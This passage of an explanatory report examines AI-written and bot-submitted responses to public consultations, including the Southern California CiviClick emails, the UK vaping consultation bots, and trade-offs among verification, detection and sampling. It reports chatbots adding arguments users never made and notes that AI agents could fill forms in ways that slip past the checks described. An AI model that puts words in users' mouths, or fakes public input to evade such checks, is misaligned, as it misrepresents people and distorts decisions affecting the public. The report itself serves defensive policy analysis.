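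AI help may also change what people say. Fung (2025), in *Publicly Available AI Tools Will Change Public Participation*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an assessment of Liverpool's local plan. The model summarised the effects on residents much as the assessment did. Fung then had it write one letter as a resident concerned about the uneven spread of green space and another as a resident who wanted stricter air quality targets. Both letters made fair points, but neither mentioned local detail or personal experience. Fung warns that the model tends to exaggerate what users ask for and add reasons they never gave.

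Suppose a care worker tells a chatbot that closing Mill Street would stop them reaching a client on Saturdays. The chatbot writes a letter that makes this point well and adds two more, about pollution on nearby roads and lost trade. Consult would probably label the letter with three themes. If 300 other residents use the same chatbot, many of their letters may contain the same additions, and the summary will then list pollution as a widespread concern even though the chatbot introduced it. Most people in the study by Röttger and colleagues left the AI's version of their opinion unchanged, so many residents may not delete points they don't hold.

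Councils could ask narrower questions, such as "What would you have to do differently on a Saturday?" People would need less help to answer, and a chatbot would have less room to add arguments.

### Letters sent through a campaign

Campaign groups supplied supporters with ready-made letters long before chatbots existed. When the letters are identical, officials can group them and report how many people sent the same text. A language model can write a different letter for each supporter, which removes the easiest way to tell that the letters have a common source.

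Officials in Southern California may have received AI-written consultation responses in 2025. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, proposed fees on new gas heaters and sales targets for electric ones. It received over 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In June, its board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

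The headline of Government Technology's republished version, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, claims more than the article supports, since the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI for these emails, though the company offers it for personalising messages.

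It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to take part. The district contacted 172 of them and five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People surprised by a letter in their name may also have been more likely to reply. Staff also found messages in different people's names sent from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

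Clevinger says the firm contacted more than half a million people. To produce 20,000 emails, the firm would have needed fewer than one in 25 of them to agree, so many of the emails could be genuine. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened the board with a legal challenge, and Klink says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

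Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments that air regulators received in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents had not sent them. Nobody has established that AI wrote the messages in either case. A false letter may put a resident on record as opposing something they support.

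### The bots in the vaping consultation

The largest recent British case of automated responses was a late 2023 consultation by the Department of Health and Social Care on phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department received 118,756 responses, identified 90,835 of them as automated and analysed the other 27,921.

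In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short study of the excluded responses in *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. More than 99.9% of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted them, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

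Some headlines blamed AI, including Bowthorpe's (2026) *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. The published evidence shows only automation. None of the excluded responses contained any free text, and all but two answered just three of the consultation's 71 questions, a total given in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, an earlier study of the tobacco and nicotine industries' arguments. A short script can submit 90,000 such responses without a language model. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the responses as "automated" and "bot-generated" and does not mention AI.

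The department says the excluded data did not fit the path people take through the form when filling it in by hand. Many responses were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore could not check this classification because the department refused to release the technical data, citing exemptions in freedom of information law.

The published description would also fit a campaign web page that let vape users submit a ready-made response with one click. The page's server would have sent thousands of identical answers from one address, bypassing the department's form. Each answer would have come from a real person, even if the department was right not to treat them as ordinary responses. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, but say the data cannot show who sent the responses or why. They point to an earlier consultation on plain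 cigarette packaging, in which campaigns accounted for 665,989 of 668,433 responses.

The bots wrote no free text, so they could have distorted only the percentages. They would not have changed the themes, which the department drew from the free-text answers, using software to group those from individuals. A large number of responses with plausible text would distort the themes as well.

Even with the bot responses removed, the 79.6% figure measures support among people who chose to respond, not among the public as a whole. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals who responded were under 18, although much of the consultation was about young people's vaping.

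Public consultations received fake comments in bulk before chatbots existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names. Language models make it easier to give each fake comment its own wording and reasons.

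### What the remedies cost

Requiring a verified identity would stop most invented respondents. It would also exclude some people without documents and deter others who fear that a landlord or employer might see what they wrote. Azzurra Moores of Demos told the Guardian that anything that keeps bots out also makes taking part harder for real people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports two lighter options. Kelly Hickler, a planner, suggests asking only for a ZIP code. This protects privacy, but software can easily supply one. Nader Afzalan, who runs a public engagement company, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. Respondents would still have to trust the authority to keep their names separate from their comments.

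Checking that the names were real would have achieved little in California, because at least some belonged to real people who had not agreed to write. An authority needs to know that the person consented. It could email each respondent a link to confirm their response as soon as it arrives, though a campaign could supply addresses that it controls. Asking for confirmation months later works badly. If the air district had counted only the letters that people confirmed, it would have discarded 170 of the 172 it checked, probably including some genuine ones.

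Detection software requires no effort from respondents, but it can wrongly exclude them. Suppose 500 of 5,000 responses are fake, and the software catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine responses. It will flag 450 fake responses and 225 genuine ones, so a third of the flagged responses will be genuine. If only 50 responses are fake, more than four-fifths of the flagged responses will be genuine.

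Software that looks for AI-written text is particularly unsuitable for finding fake responses, because it would also flag a care worker who used AI for help with English. Signs of automated submission, such as bursts of responses or identical completion times, are a better guide. In *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a survey after a long fire in Tustin, California, researchers used such signs to remove bots. They could not identify the bots from their written answers, because those answers made sense.

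A pattern that exposes bots in one consultation may fail in another. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left 5% of questions blank on average, compared with 13% for probable humans, whereas the vaping bots left nearly everything blank. A current AI agent can work through a form page by page and write something different in every box, so the department's 2023 check on how people moved through the form would probably miss it. Smaller public bodies may lack even that check. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes Maani and Gilmore's warning that those with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk.

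Officials can limit the damage by setting flagged responses aside instead of deleting them, reading a sample of them, and publishing the results with and without the flagged responses. Publishing the exact test would help the next attacker, but an independent auditor could examine the technical data in confidence. Nobody outside government appears to have examined the data from the vaping consultation.

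California's Senate Bill 1159 would exclude AI systems from the meaning of "person" and "member of the public" in several of the state's laws on public participation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 in May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records. When senators asked how local governments would tell bots from people, the bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties, Citizen Portal reports. Such a law would let an agency disregard bots but would not help it identify them. A resident who writes with a chatbot is still a person, so their letter should still count.

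Officials could avoid much of the problem by counting reasons instead of responses. They already have a duty to consider an important objection even if only one person makes it, and 20,000 copies of an argument do not make it stronger. Under this approach, the vaping bots would have had no influence, because they gave no reasons. The drawback is that genuine campaigns would lose some of their influence. If 12,000 residents back the same letter, officials learn how strongly people feel, which a list of reasons would leave out.

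Even if officials count reasons, they still need to know who is writing. They can check a claim about the price of heat pumps whoever sends it, but if someone writes that their shop lost a third of its trade because of a trial road closure, the claim is worthless unless the shop exists. Officials could ask for proof of identity only when they plan to rely on a personal experience like this, which would spare most respondents the check. They would also need time to answer the many distinct objections that a model can generate in minutes, including some invented to cause delay.

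Bots cannot inflate the number of responses when an authority selects participants by lot from an address register. Camden drew its panel from volunteers in an open online round, which gives less protection, although a fake volunteer would have struggled to join the video calls. Limiting responses to a sample also means that most people cannot influence the count, and most of those invited may not volunteer, as happened with the Finnish assembly.

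An authority can combine a random sample with an open call. The health department could have asked 1,000 randomly chosen adults about disposable vapes, which would have measured support to within about three percentage points if everyone had answered. It could have kept the open consultation for shopkeepers, teachers and former smokers who had something to explain, and let them use any help they needed to write their responses.
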